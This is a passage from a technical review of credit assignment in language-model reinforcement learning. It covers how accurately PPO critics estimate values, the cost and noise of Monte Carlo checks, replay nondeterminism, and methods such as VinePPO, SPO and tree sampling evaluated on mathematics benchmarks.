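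Shan and colleagues obtained a more favourable result with the critic they had trained on a frozen policy. They generated eight candidate segments for each of 1,024 problems and estimated each segment's value from 32 continuations.

| Candidates | Critic picks the best | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.4% | 50% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 25% |
| 8 | 20.4% | 12.5% |

With about a thousand problems, the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points, so the critic did better than chance in every row. Its true accuracy may be somewhat higher, because the candidate that looks best from 32 continuations is sometimes not the best. The table only partly supports Shan and colleagues' description of accuracy as falling quickly towards chance as the number of candidates grows, since the critic was right 1.2 times as often as a random guess with two candidates and 1.6 times as often with eight.

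At least two differences between the experiments could explain why this critic ranked candidates better than the one in the MATH audit. It trained on a fixed policy. Its candidates were also longer, averaging about 120 tokens, whereas Kazemnejad and colleagues tried to split any step longer than 100 characters. Longer candidates can differ more in value, which makes the best one easier to identify.

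Poor ranking did little direct harm in these training runs because they used $\lambda=1$, where the only prediction that affects a step's credit is the one made before it. All five candidates share that prediction, so the critic's ranking of them doesn't affect which ones PPO reinforces. With $\lambda=0$, PPO would reinforce whichever step the critic scored highest, so a critic that ranks at chance would give it almost no useful guidance.

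### Why a high explained variance can hide this

The critic that ranked steps near chance did well on a common measure of critic quality. Kazemnejad and colleagues reported an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9 and concluded that the critic was well trained. They calculated it as

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_g (v_g - \hat v_g)^2}{\sum_g (v_g - \bar v)^2},$$

where $v_g$ is the reference value at prefix $g$, $\hat v_g$ is the critic's prediction and $\bar v$ is the average reference value. A perfect critic scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

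A critic can score well on this measure just by recognizing which problems are hard. Suppose the policy solves half of the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that looks only at the problem predicts 0.95 or 0.05 and never changes its prediction during a response. If we use the observed outcomes as the targets, their variance is 0.25 and the critic's mean squared error is $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$. Its explained variance is therefore

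$$1 - \frac{0.0475}{0.25} = 0.81.$$

This critic's predictions don't depend on the steps, so it would give all five candidates in the ranking test the same prediction, and the credit computed from it would never distinguish a good step from a mistake.

Using Monte Carlo values as the targets, as Kazemnejad and colleagues did, raises the score further. Within responses to one problem, these values vary no more than the outcomes do, so if all responses have the same length, the critic's mean squared error is at most 0.0475. The variance between the two kinds of problem is still 0.2025, so the score is at least 0.81. A critic that has learned little beyond which problems are hard could therefore score 0.7 to 0.9.

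A more useful version would subtract each response's average from both the predictions and the references before calculating the score. The critic in the example would then score 0. Li and colleagues use the same subtraction to separate the error within a response from the error in its average.

### What the critics get right

Li and colleagues found that during training, PPO's critic became better at telling successful responses from failed ones. They averaged its predictions over each response and calculated the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful response has a higher average than a randomly chosen failed one. A critic that can't tell them apart scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

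Much of this ability may again come from recognizing the problem. Each batch contained eight responses to each of 64 problems, so most comparisons paired responses to different problems. In the example with success rates of 95% and 5%, the critic that looks only at the problem has an AUC of 0.95. Comparing only responses to the same problem would measure what the critic learns from the response itself.

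While the AUC rose, the share of the critic's variation that lay within responses fell. This could be because predictions became flatter within each response or because predictions for different responses moved further apart. For example, if the variance within responses stays at 0.01 while the variance between them grows from 0.03 to 0.09, the share drops from 25% to 10%.

Some of the flattening in the critic's predictions may be correct. In the PPO run that Wang and colleagues audited, the share of neighbouring points with no measured change in value rose from 32.5% to 51.4%. If the policy increasingly either solves or fails a given problem reliably, an exact critic's predictions would also vary less within a response. However, this was a different run with a larger model, and the rise doesn't explain why critics miss the sharp changes that remain.

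A trained critic's estimates also reflect the particular policy it evaluates. Shan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5, a far more capable model, to estimate Qwen3-8B-Base's chance of success from partial solutions. GPT-5's mean squared error was 0.164, or 0.129 when the prompt described the policy's size and average success rate. The standard critic's error was 0.067, about half the lower of those figures. Judging whether a partial solution looks right is therefore not enough to predict how often a weaker model will complete it. A critic can learn some of the missing information about the policy from outcomes.

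A critic that estimates each problem's difficulty is a useful baseline because it removes much of the noise from mixing easy and hard problems in one batch. GRPO and RLOO get similar information from their group averages. A critic can provide it when there is only one response per problem. When there are several, the critic's main advantage would be in estimating how value changes within a response, which is where it performs worst in the audits.

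### How widely the results apply

The audits cover a narrow range of tasks and models. All the problems are mathematical except in one test, where Shan and colleagues measured a critic's error on science questions. The policies have 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest critic has 14 billion. Responses had at most 1,024 tokens in the MATH experiments and 8,192 in the other three. Critics may behave differently in much larger models, on longer responses, or on tasks such as programming, where running a test partway through an attempt can show whether it is working.

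The choice of points also affects what an audit can find. With nine points in a response of 2,000 tokens, neighbouring points are 200 tokens apart. If the policy makes a mistake and corrects it between two points, the value may be the same at both, and the audit would then not show whether the critic tracked the drop and recovery. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and attribute it to the amount of computation that sampling requires.

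All four audits appear in papers that propose an alternative to the standard critic, so their authors had a reason to look for its failures and to choose measures that reveal them. Kazemnejad and colleagues, however, tuned PPO extensively before comparing it with their own method. The audits by Li and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues are also not fully independent, since the two papers share six authors.

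Differences between training runs add further uncertainty. When Wang and colleagues compared PPO's critic with their own during training, they calculated confidence intervals by resampling responses while keeping the problems and trained models fixed. These intervals don't measure how much the result would change if they trained the critic again. The large differences between seeds in the critic-size experiment suggest that it could change considerably.

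## How far the reference values can be trusted

The audits in the last section compared critics with Monte Carlo values, which are themselves estimates. These estimates are accurate enough to show that critics often miss large changes in value. They are much less useful for checking the credit of a single token, because most tokens hardly change the chance of success, and measuring a small change can take thousands of continuations.

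### How many continuations one change takes

The credit for a step depends on the difference between the values before and after it. If the continuations from the two prefixes are independent, the variances of the two estimates add. When both values are near 0.5, the difference therefore has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5/K}$, about 1.4 times that of a single value. The table gives both standard errors. Its last three columns show how often the measured change would have the right sign for true changes of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2, counting a tie as half right.

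| Continuations per prefix | Error of one value | Error of a difference | Change of 0.01 | Change of 0.05 | Change of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.167 | 0.236 | 52% | 58% | 80% |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.177 | 52% | 61% | 87% |
| 32 | 0.088 | 0.125 | 53% | 66% | 95% |
| 128 | 0.044 | 0.063 | 56% | 79% | over 99% |
| 256 | 0.031 | 0.044 | 59% | 87% | over 99% |

Even with 256 continuations from each prefix, about one in eight changes of 0.05 would appear to go the wrong way. It takes about 800 continuations from each prefix for a change of 0.05 to equal two standard errors, and about 20,000 for a change of 0.01. Even with that many continuations, a real change would pass a two-standard-error test only half the time, because its estimate is as likely to be too small as too large. Passing 80% of the time takes about 1,600 continuations for a change of 0.05 and 40,000 for a change of 0.01.

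Checking a prefix takes the most continuations when success is most in doubt, and fewer when the outcome is nearly certain. Around a value of 0.9, detecting a change of 0.05 takes about 290 continuations per prefix instead of 800.

Kazemnejad and colleagues note that the variance of their 256-sample reference is at most about 0.001. This corresponds to a standard error of 0.031, more than half of the 0.05 by which they allowed a prediction to differ from the reference. If the true value were 0.5, a perfect critic's prediction would fall outside this tolerance between 11% and 12% of the time. If it were 0.9, this would happen less than 1% of the time. Even at its best, the real critic missed on about a third of prefixes, which is too often for noise in the reference to explain.

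Searching a whole response for its decisive token is riskier. Suppose a response has 4,000 tokens and none of them changes the value from 0.5. With 256 continuations per prefix, about 180 of the measured changes would exceed two standard errors by chance, and the largest would be around 0.16. Someone who picked the largest change would wrongly conclude that its token was decisive. One safeguard is to choose candidates with one set of continuations and measure them again with a fresh set.

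A critic's average accuracy is much cheaper to check. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the outcomes of two independent continuations from the same prefix, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat V_\phi(s)-R_1\big)\big(\hat V_\phi(s)-R_2\big)\Big] = e(s)^2,$$

because each factor averages to the critic error $e(s)$ and the two outcomes are independent. Averaging this product over many prefixes gives the critic's mean squared error without any bias from sampling noise. With 10,000 prefixes from different responses and a nearly exact critic, the standard error is at most about 0.0025, at a cost of only 20,000 continuations. The same 20,000 continuations are only half of what it takes to resolve one change of 0.01.

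### The cost of checking one batch

Suppose we wanted to check every token in one training batch of 512 responses with 4,000 tokens each. At 256 continuations per prefix, this takes

$$512 \times 4{,}000 \times 256 \approx 524 \text{ million continuations.}$$

If continuations average 2,000 tokens, they total about a trillion. Kazemnejad and colleagues report speeds of up to 5,000 tokens per second for a 7-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. At that speed, generating the batch would take about seven minutes, and checking it would take more than six and a half years. Resolving changes of 0.01, with 20,000 continuations per prefix, would take about 520 years.

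Checking only the boundaries between reasoning steps takes far less compute. With twenty boundaries per response, the batch needs about 2.6 million continuations, or twelve days on one A100. This is practical for an occasional audit on a larger cluster, but a PPO run may produce hundreds of such batches. The check also measures only the credit of whole steps.

### How stable small samples are

If large samples take too much compute, it matters how misleading small ones are. In *FORKGRPO*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with a diffusion language model. Such a model starts from a sequence of masked positions and fills them in, not necessarily from left to right. In this training method, it does fill them in from left to right, so each partial response has a prefix, as in an ordinary language model.

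The method samples continuations from several points in a response and uses their average rewards to assign credit to the segments between those points. To choose the number of continuations, Jia and colleagues sampled 32 from each of several partial responses and treated their average reward as the reference. They then drew smaller subsets of the 32, repeating the draw 20 times, and compared the subset averages with the reference.

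| Continuations in the subset | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of a value | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Agreement on the direction of change | 74.4% | 84.1% | 92.3% | 94.8% |

The rewards on GSM8K were +1 and −1, so the errors are presumably twice as large as they would be with rewards of 1 and 0. Jia and colleagues concluded that eight continuations were a good compromise between reliable credit and the number of points they could sample.

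The table makes small samples look more reliable than they are, because each subset is drawn from the same 32 outcomes that make up its reference. A subset of all 32 would have zero error. For a subset of size $K$, the expected squared difference from the reference is proportional to $1/K - 1/32$, while the expected squared error against the true value is proportional to $1/K$. At $K=16$, this makes the typical error look about 30% smaller than it is. The reference is also imprecise because it averages only 32 outcomes, which gives it a standard error of 0.088 when the success rate is near one half.

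The agreement on direction may also be inflated because the paper's formula counts two zero changes as agreement, and zero changes are common when nearly all continuations succeed or nearly all fail. The average error falls by a factor of three between 4 and 8 continuations, while sampling theory predicts a factor of about 1.5. The general improvement with more continuations is credible, but the individual entries deserve less weight.

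Jia and colleagues do allow for noise when they assign credit. They multiply each measured change $\Delta$ by

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{\Delta^2+u},$$

where $u$ is an upper bound on the squared sampling error. For a 0/1 reward and eight continuations, $u$ is 0.0625. A measured change of 0.25 then shrinks to half its size, and a change of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.014. This suppresses much of the noise, but it also suppresses real changes of the size that most steps produce.

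### Why identical requests can give different credit

All of these calculations assume that feeding a prefix back to the model puts it in the same state as when it first wrote the text. This would be true in exact arithmetic, but processors round the result of each addition, so the total of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the terms. That order can change with the number of requests in a batch, and with whether the model reads a text all at once or generates it token by token. The resulting differences in probability are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response may then differ too.

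Matteson (*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, 2026) measured how much this affects token credit on GSM8K. The model wrote eight responses to each problem, and Matteson selected tokens where the most probable option was less than about 2.7 times as likely as the second most probable. At each one, the model continued several times from the token it had chosen and several times from the best alternative. The estimated credit was the difference between the two success rates.

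The experiment repeated this measurement in three passes with the same random seeds:

- In the resumed pass, the model continued from the internal state that the software had stored while it generated the original response.
- In the repeat pass, the software received exactly the same requests again, with the stored state still available.
- In the re-fed pass, the software first deleted the stored state, so the model had to process the text of the prefix afresh.

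Without rounding differences, all three passes would give identical results. The table shows how often the repeat and re-fed passes differed from the resumed pass on whether a token's credit was positive, negative or zero. It covers tokens with nonzero credit in at least one pass.

| Model and setup | Continuations per option | Repeat pass differs | Re-fed pass differs | Excess from re-feeding (points) |
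|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4 | 15.1% | 33.8% | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 | 10.4% | 35.7% | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 16 | 23.0% | 36.8% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no random sampling in continuations | 1 | 13.8% | 40.2% | 26.5 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo-7B, trained with GRPO | 4 | 9.1% | 35.4% | 26.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 4 | 20.8% | 48.6% | 27.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, batch-invariant kernels | 4 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

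Results from identical requests disagreed on 9% to 23% of the tokens, and re-feeding the text added 14 to 28 percentage points. Part of this increase arises because the experiment could count a token that had nonzero credit only in the re-fed pass. Counting only tokens with nonzero credit in the resumed pass lowers the increase to between 7 and 21 points.

Most disagreements were between zero and a small positive or negative credit. Re-feeding flipped the sign of the credit for 0.5% to 6.2% of tokens, compared with up to 5.9% for the repeat pass. In the main setup with four continuations, re-feeding changed the credit by −0.011 on average (95% confidence interval −0.029 to 0.006), so there was no clear bias and averages over many tokens can still be used.

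Choosing individual tokens by their estimated credit is less safe. To imitate methods that look for critical tokens, Matteson selected every token whose estimated credit was at least 0.5 in either direction. In the main setup, the overlap between the resumed and re-fed selections was 0.68, meaning that 68% of the tokens in at least one selection were in both. The overlap between the resumed and repeat selections was 0.84. If each selection had 100 tokens, these overlaps would correspond to about 81 and 91 shared tokens. Across all setups with ordinary kernels, the overlap ranged from 0.34 to 0.90 with re-feeding and from 0.63 to 0.96 with repetition.

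This happens because a small change in credit can move a token across the cutoff. With four continuations per option, credit can only change in steps of 0.25, so one different outcome can lower a token from 0.5 to 0.25 and drop it from the selection. Whenever the two estimates disagreed over selection, at least one was within one step of the cutoff. The overlap under re-feeding rose from 0.68 with four continuations to 0.90 with sixteen.

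A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the processor. Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. In a rerun on ten problems with these kernels, all three passes gave the same credit for all 395 tokens tested. This is strong evidence that the order of arithmetic caused the earlier differences between passes. The kernels make generation somewhat slower.

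This replay noise doesn't add to the sampling errors calculated above, because an audit normally draws fresh random continuations anyway, and replacing one random continuation with another doesn't make the average less accurate. Re-feeding probably causes more disagreement than repetition because it changes the model's calculations at more tokens. The repeat pass exactly reproduced the probability of the first token after the selected one at 61% to 94% of tokens, but the re-fed pass did so at only 2.6% to 5.7%. The experiment does show that fixing the random seed doesn't make a few continuations a reproducible measurement.

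The experiment covers one kind of problem, one version of the generation software and one type of processor, and it includes only tokens where the model's top choices had nearly equal probabilities. It has only one re-fed pass, so it can't show how closely two re-fed measurements agree. Matteson develops software for saving a model's internal state, so he has an interest in the result, but he recommends batch-invariant kernels, which other developers made, ahead of that approach.

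### When the text doesn't contain the whole state

In a mathematics problem, rounding aside, the prefix contains everything that affects how the model continues. An agent that uses tools or acts in an environment also depends on things that may not appear in its text. Chenchen Zhang's survey of credit assignment gives a proof that this can make credit impossible to determine from a log. To put this in terms of tools, suppose an agent always succeeds, using tool A half the time and tool B the other half, and a hidden setting controls its choice. Tool A might always work while tool B works only under the setting that makes the agent choose it, or the reverse might be true. The log would be the same in both cases, so no one could tell from it which tool is better.

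An audit of agents therefore has to restore the environment as well as the text. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Haiyue Zhang, 2026) did this in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent carries out tasks by typing commands. Zhang selected 172 turns from 43 recorded attempts. At each turn, the agent took either its original action or one of four alternatives, and a fixed 7-billion-parameter model then continued the task. The credit for the original action was its success rate minus the average success rate of the alternatives.

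Haiyue Zhang ran 16 continuations for each of the five actions, then repeated everything with new random seeds, for 27,520 in total. Both sets estimate the same 172 credits, so comparing them tests the reproducibility of the reference values used to judge credit scores.

The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, was 0.736. The Spearman correlation, which uses only their order, was 0.330. A likely reason for the gap is that a few turns had large effects that appeared in both sets, while most had effects close to zero, whose order changed between sets because of noise. With one continuation per action in the first set instead of 16, both correlations were 0.236, so the extra sampling raised the Pearson correlation much more than the Spearman.

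Only 3 of the 172 credits in the second set were distinguishable from zero. The test was strict because it used separate 99% confidence intervals for the five success rates and combined their worst cases. But even with an ordinary standard error, a credit at a success rate of 10% would have to exceed about 0.17 to be distinguishable from zero.

The two sets of credits agreed better within individual attempts. The median Spearman correlation across the four turns of an attempt was 0.600, but the correlation was undefined for 14 of the 43 attempts because all four turns had the same credit in at least one set. Of the 150 pairs of turns without a tie, 103 had the same order in both sets. The reference values can therefore often be used to judge which of two turns in an attempt mattered more, but they are unreliable for ranking all 172 turns together.

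The audit tested two credit scores for an agent's steps, not a PPO critic. The likelihood score measured how much more likely an action looked once the outcome was known, and the other score came from a 72-billion-parameter model used as a judge. In an earlier and larger set of replays, with only three continuations per action, the median correlation with the measured credits was 0.114 for the judge and 0.019 for the likelihood score. These correlations are low partly because the measured credits are noisy, so they don't show how well the scores would correlate with exact values.

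In a further experiment, a higher success rate was only weak evidence that a score had located the mistakes. For 30 failed attempts, Haiyue Zhang used the score to choose a turn and the first set of continuations to choose an alternative action there. On the second set, the alternative succeeded 8.5 percentage points more often than the original action. When Zhang chose turns at random and picked alternatives by the same rule, the success rate was only 3.3 points lower (interval −2.1 to 13.3). Much of the gain may have come from trying several actions, with little help from the score.

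The continuations took 28 hours on one A100, or about ten minutes per turn. They ran at roughly 800 tokens per second, a sixth of the speed assumed in the estimate above, so real checks can take considerably more GPU time than estimated.

### A value expires when the policy changes

Even without sampling noise, a Monte Carlo value describes only one policy under one set of conditions. Chenchen Zhang points out in a survey that changing the policy that generates the continuations, the length limit, the grader or the source of randomness changes the quantity being measured.

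A prefix's value depends on the length limit and the sampling temperature. If a prefix is 1,000 tokens long and the policy needs another 100 to finish, the value is close to 0 under a limit of 1,024 tokens but may be close to 1 under a limit of 8,192. Temperature controls how often the policy picks less likely tokens, so a prefix that leads to the right answer when the policy always picks its most probable token may often lead to a wrong one under random sampling.

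A reference value applies only to the policy it was measured on, and PPO changes the policy each time it trains on a batch. Early in a run, a sign error might lower the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.2 because the policy rarely corrects it. Later, if the policy has learned to check its work, the same error in the same text might lower the chance only from 0.95 to 0.9.

Checking a training run later requires the parameters saved at the iteration being checked, along with the sampling settings and the grader. Continuations sampled from the finished model would instead measure how well that model does when it continues text an earlier version wrote. Many runs save parameters only occasionally, and the exact values for the iterations in between can't be obtained unless someone can reproduce that part of the training.

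### A high value doesn't mean sound reasoning

If the reward depends only on the final answer, a prefix can have a high value even though its reasoning is poor. For example, a policy asked to simplify 16/64 might cancel the two sixes and write 1/4, which is the right answer reached by an invalid step. Nearly every continuation from there would earn the reward, so even a perfect measurement would give the prefix a value near 1. If the policy often fails on such problems, the invalid step also has a large positive advantage, and PPO reinforces it, as it is designed to.

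A valid step can also have a low value. The policy may begin a sound proof that it can't finish, when a guess would have been more likely to match the reference answer. A serious mistake may leave the value almost unchanged if the policy usually corrects it.

Some methods nevertheless use continuations to label steps as right or wrong. Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method for training models to score reasoning steps, labels a step correct if enough sampled continuations reach the right answer, according to Chenchen Zhang's survey. The label is a reasonable guess when wrong steps usually lead to wrong answers. It fails in the cases above, and more continuations don't help, because they only estimate the success rate more precisely. Finding unsound steps requires checking the reasoning itself.

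### Reading credit as a record of training

A log of PPO's normalized advantage estimates can show exactly how much weight each token received at the start of an iteration. This holds even if the critic was inaccurate, because PPO computes its updates from the critic's estimates rather than the true advantages. Clipping may remove a token's contribution from later updates in the same iteration, so the log would also have to record clipping to cover those updates.

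The weight still isn't the same as the change in the model. All tokens share the network's parameters, so updates for other tokens can also make a token more probable. Comparing the token's probability before and after the iteration measures the total change directly and requires no continuations.

A large advantage is good evidence that the update reinforced a token, but weak evidence that the token helped. With $\lambda=1$, even filler and mistakes that the policy later corrected normally get positive credit in a correct response, at least before normalization. Only the critic's predictions distinguish these tokens from the ones that helped, and the audits found those predictions unreliable within a response.

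Testing whether a token or step helped requires sampling continuations from the saved policy. For one token that changes the chance of success by 0.02, a two-standard-error test near a value of 0.5 needs about 5,000 continuations from each of two prefixes. A kind of step that occurs in many responses, such as checking an intermediate result, needs far fewer continuations per example. With 1,000 examples from different responses and nine continuations from each prefix, or 18,000 in total, the average change has a standard error of at most about 0.0075, small enough to detect an average effect of 0.02. The result would apply only to the average, and checking could still have helped in some of those responses and done harm in others.

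## Experiments that replace the critic with samples or remove it

Checking the critic's value at every token by sampling takes too much computation, but sampling at a few points in each response is practical during training. If a model trained on sampled values is better than one trained with a critic, the critic's errors may have been making PPO's results worse. Another experiment removes the values within a response altogether to see whether the trained model gets worse.

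### How VinePPO assigns credit

VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al.) replaces PPO's critic with Monte Carlo value estimates and keeps the rest of PPO. It is named after the "vine" variant of Trust Region Policy Optimization, which also sampled several continuations from one state.

The policy first writes its responses as usual. VinePPO then does the following:

1. It splits each response into steps. On GSM8K every line is a step. On MATH it splits at line breaks and at punctuation outside formulas, then tries to divide long steps further, for example at equals signs.
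2. At the start of each step, it samples $K$ continuations from the current policy and averages their rewards.
3. It subtracts the value before the step from the value after it. For the last step, the response's actual reward takes the place of the value after.
4. It gives this difference to every token in the step, and PPO makes its clipped update.

If $b_j$ is the prefix before step $j$, the credit for that step is

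$$\hat A_j = \hat V_{\text{MC}}(b_{j+1}) - \hat V_{\text{MC}}(b_j).$$

The continuations serve only to estimate values, and the policy doesn't train on them.

In the failed four-step response from the first section, the true values before the steps were 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. Of the nine continuations from each of these prefixes, 5, 4, 8 and 1 might succeed. The table compares the resulting credit with the credit other methods assign.

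| Step | True advantage | VinePPO, K = 9 | PPO, exact critic, λ = 1 | RLOO, 4 of 8 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.11 | −0.5 | −0.57 |
| 2 | +0.4 | +0.44 | −0.5 | −0.57 |
| 3 | −0.8 | −0.78 | −0.9 | −0.57 |
| 4 | −0.1 | −0.11 | −0.1 | −0.57 |

VinePPO rewards the good second step even though the response failed. The plain policy gradient is still correct on average for any $K$, including $K=1$. Giving all the tokens in a step the same credit doesn't change this, because the gradient for a step is the sum of the gradients for its tokens. But PPO then reinforces a filler word in a good step as strongly as the calculation beside it.

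### Training results

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained RhoMath, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and DeepSeekMath, with 7 billion, on MATH and GSM8K separately. Every method started from the same supervised model and used 64 responses per problem, eight in each of eight passes through the data. The researchers tuned PPO on the smaller model and used those settings for PPO and VinePPO on both models, without tuning VinePPO separately.

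VinePPO had the highest test accuracy in all four combinations of model and dataset, ahead of PPO, GRPO, RLOO and two methods that don't use reinforcement learning. PPO's accuracy with the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH was 42.8%. VinePPO's lead was larger on MATH than on GSM8K, whose problems are easier. VinePPO also had higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy, which suggests that what it learned from each problem carried over better to new ones.

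Each accuracy is an average over 16 rounds of sampled answers. Averaging removes most of the randomness in testing a model, but it doesn't measure how much the accuracy would change in a second training run.

VinePPO's iterations are slower, but it needed fewer of them to match PPO's best accuracy on MATH.

| Model | PPO, seconds per iteration | VinePPO, seconds per iteration | Reduction in iterations to match PPO | Reduction in time to match PPO |
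|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 | 380 | 9 times | 3.0 times |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 | 583 | 2.8 times | 1.51 times |

The figures for the larger model are consistent, since 2.8 times fewer iterations, each taking 1.87 times as long, gives a 1.5-fold saving in time. For the smaller model, the same calculation gives 1.9 instead of the reported 3.0. Shorter iterations early in the run, when VinePPO caught up with PPO, could explain the difference.

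VinePPO also samples more than PPO for the same number of training responses. It generates 90 continuations for a response with ten steps, so its updates draw on far more checked answers. Comparing the two methods by time is therefore fairer, and VinePPO still performs better.

Kazemnejad and colleagues also tested RhoMath with 1, 3 and 9 continuations. Each increase improved accuracy and sped up learning per hour, even though iterations took longer. Even the small values worked well.

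In another test, which covered the first third of training, VinePPO benefited from a higher sampling temperature, while PPO's training diverged at a temperature of 1.0. Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute this to the critic, which has to estimate values for more varied text. Li and colleagues trained two newer models with PPO at the same temperature, so PPO doesn't always fail there.

### Was the critic's inaccuracy the cause?

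Kazemnejad and colleagues say that PPO and VinePPO differ only in how they estimate values, so the comparison isolates the effect of credit assignment. But their PPO runs used $\lambda=1$, so the credit formula differed too. PPO subtracted the critic's prediction from the final reward, while VinePPO subtracted the value before each step from the value after it, as PPO would with $\lambda=0$ and whole steps as actions. The table above shows that this difference matters even when the critic is exact.

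As an earlier section showed, critic errors don't bias the plain policy gradient at $\lambda=1$, the setting used here. Apart from the effects of clipping, normalization and reusing a batch, both methods therefore push the policy in the right direction on average, so VinePPO's main advantage should be lower noise.

A step that doesn't change the chance of success should get zero credit, so any credit it does get is noise. To show where the reduction comes from, the table gives the average squared credit for such a step at two prefixes, one where the outcome is uncertain and one where success is almost certain. The critic that Shan and colleagues audited typically had an error of 0.26.

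| Chance of success | PPO, exact critic | PPO, critic off by 0.26 | VinePPO, K = 1 | VinePPO, K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.056 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.078 | 0.020 | 0.002 |

When the outcome is uncertain, a perfect critic would help PPO only a little. Nearly all of VinePPO's noise reduction then comes from replacing the single outcome with an average of nine outcomes. When success is almost certain, the critic's error causes most of PPO's noise, and even one continuation per prefix does better. The second case is probably common in these experiments, because most steps in the MATH responses had little or no effect on the chance of success. This may be why small values of $K$ worked.

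So the critic's inaccuracy probably explains part of the gap, but the experiment doesn't show how much. A run that used Monte Carlo values only as the baseline, with credit $R-\hat V_{\text{MC}}(b_j)$, would help to separate the two effects. Comparing it with PPO would show the benefit of a better baseline, and comparing it with VinePPO would show the benefit of taking differences. The critic's inaccuracy may still indirectly cause both effects, because with accurate predictions PPO could use a low $\lambda$ and take differences itself, whereas the tuning favoured $\lambda=1$.

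VinePPO also differs from ordinary PPO in leaving steps with zero credit out of the loss, which Kazemnejad and colleagues think helps it stay closer to the starting model. Zero credit is common when all nine continuations succeed, or all fail, both before and after a step. Ordinary PPO would keep such a step in the loss, and normalization could give it a small positive or negative credit. A later experiment showed that leaving tokens out of the loss can have a large effect of its own.

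### How noisy credit can still help

Nine continuations give a noisy estimate of a single step's effect. If a step raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.55, the measured change is positive 49% of the time, zero 18% of the time and negative 33% of the time. But the policy learns from many steps. If 100 similar steps occur in different responses, their average measured change has a standard error of 0.024 and is positive about 98% of the time.

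This works because the sampling errors are independent and average to zero. The steps also have to be similar enough for the network to treat them alike, and the policy must not change much while the steps are being collected. A critic's errors don't average out like this. If its estimate doesn't fall after a certain kind of mistake, it will probably be wrong in the same way in all 100 responses, which biases the update if $\lambda$ is low. Noisy unbiased values can therefore train a better policy than less noisy predictions that repeat the same error.

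### Sampling at fewer points

VinePPO needs much more compute as responses grow, because there are more steps to sample from and each continuation is longer. If a response has $S$ equal steps, and the $K$ continuations sampled from each step end at about the same point as the response, the continuations contain about $KS/2$ times as many tokens as the response. With nine continuations per step, that is 45 times as many for ten steps and 450 times as many for a hundred.

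Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization* (SPO), sampled continuations at fewer points. For short responses, SPO starts a new segment after every five tokens to which the policy gave a low probability, on the reasoning that the solution could have gone another way at those tokens. It samples nine continuations at each boundary. With RhoMath on GSM8K, SPO was more accurate than VinePPO and spent less time generating text. Shortening the segments from 100 low-probability tokens to five improved results a lot, and shortening them from five to two improved results slightly.

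For long responses, Guo and colleagues sampled in a tree. For each problem, the policy writes six openings, continues each in six ways, and finishes each of those in six ways, which gives 216 complete responses. The value of a branch is the average reward of the responses that grew from it, and its credit is that value minus the average value of its siblings. The branches also serve as training text, unlike VinePPO's continuations, so less of the sampled text is wasted. In *TreeRL*, Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025) also sampled in a tree but branched where the policy was uncertain. They report better results in mathematics and programming than ordinary training on separate responses.

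Guo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with their tree method and with GRPO, limiting responses to 2,000 and then 4,000 tokens. The table gives its accuracy on MATH500 under different length limits.

| Limit in testing | Before training | GRPO | Tree sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 tokens | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32,000 tokens | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

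The lead over GRPO almost disappears when the model has plenty of tokens to reason with. Tree sampling seems mainly to have taught the model to reach answers in fewer tokens, which is useful but different from solving harder problems.

### The effect of leaving tokens out

SPO also uses a probability mask, which applies the credit only to low-probability tokens. Guo and colleagues tested the mask on its own by adding it to GRPO, which doesn't estimate values within the response. The table gives RhoMath's accuracy on GSM8K.

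| Method | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| SPO, credit by segment | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The mask raised GRPO's accuracy by 7.9 points without any estimate of which steps had helped. Sampled credit added 9.3 points when neither method had the mask, but only 3.1 when both did. Guo and colleagues suggest that the mask puts credit on the tokens that could have changed the outcome, and that it may also reduce overfitting. A method that assigns credit by sampling can therefore beat GRPO by a wide margin even when much of the gain comes from something simpler. VinePPO drops steps with zero credit, so part of its gain may also come from that rather than from better credit estimates.

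A better test would keep the method the same and scramble which tokens get more credit. Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, did this on GSM8K with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They hid one calculation or sentence at a time and measured how much this lowered the probability the model assigned to its own final answer. Tokens in passages with a large effect received up to four times the normal weight in the update, and tokens in unimportant passages received as little as half. For comparison, they also tried random weights and reversed weights, which gave the least important passages the most weight. The accuracies are averages over three training runs.

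| Model | Equal weights | By importance | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.4% | 84.3% | 82.5% | 81.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.6% | 86.7% | 85.8% | 85.3% |
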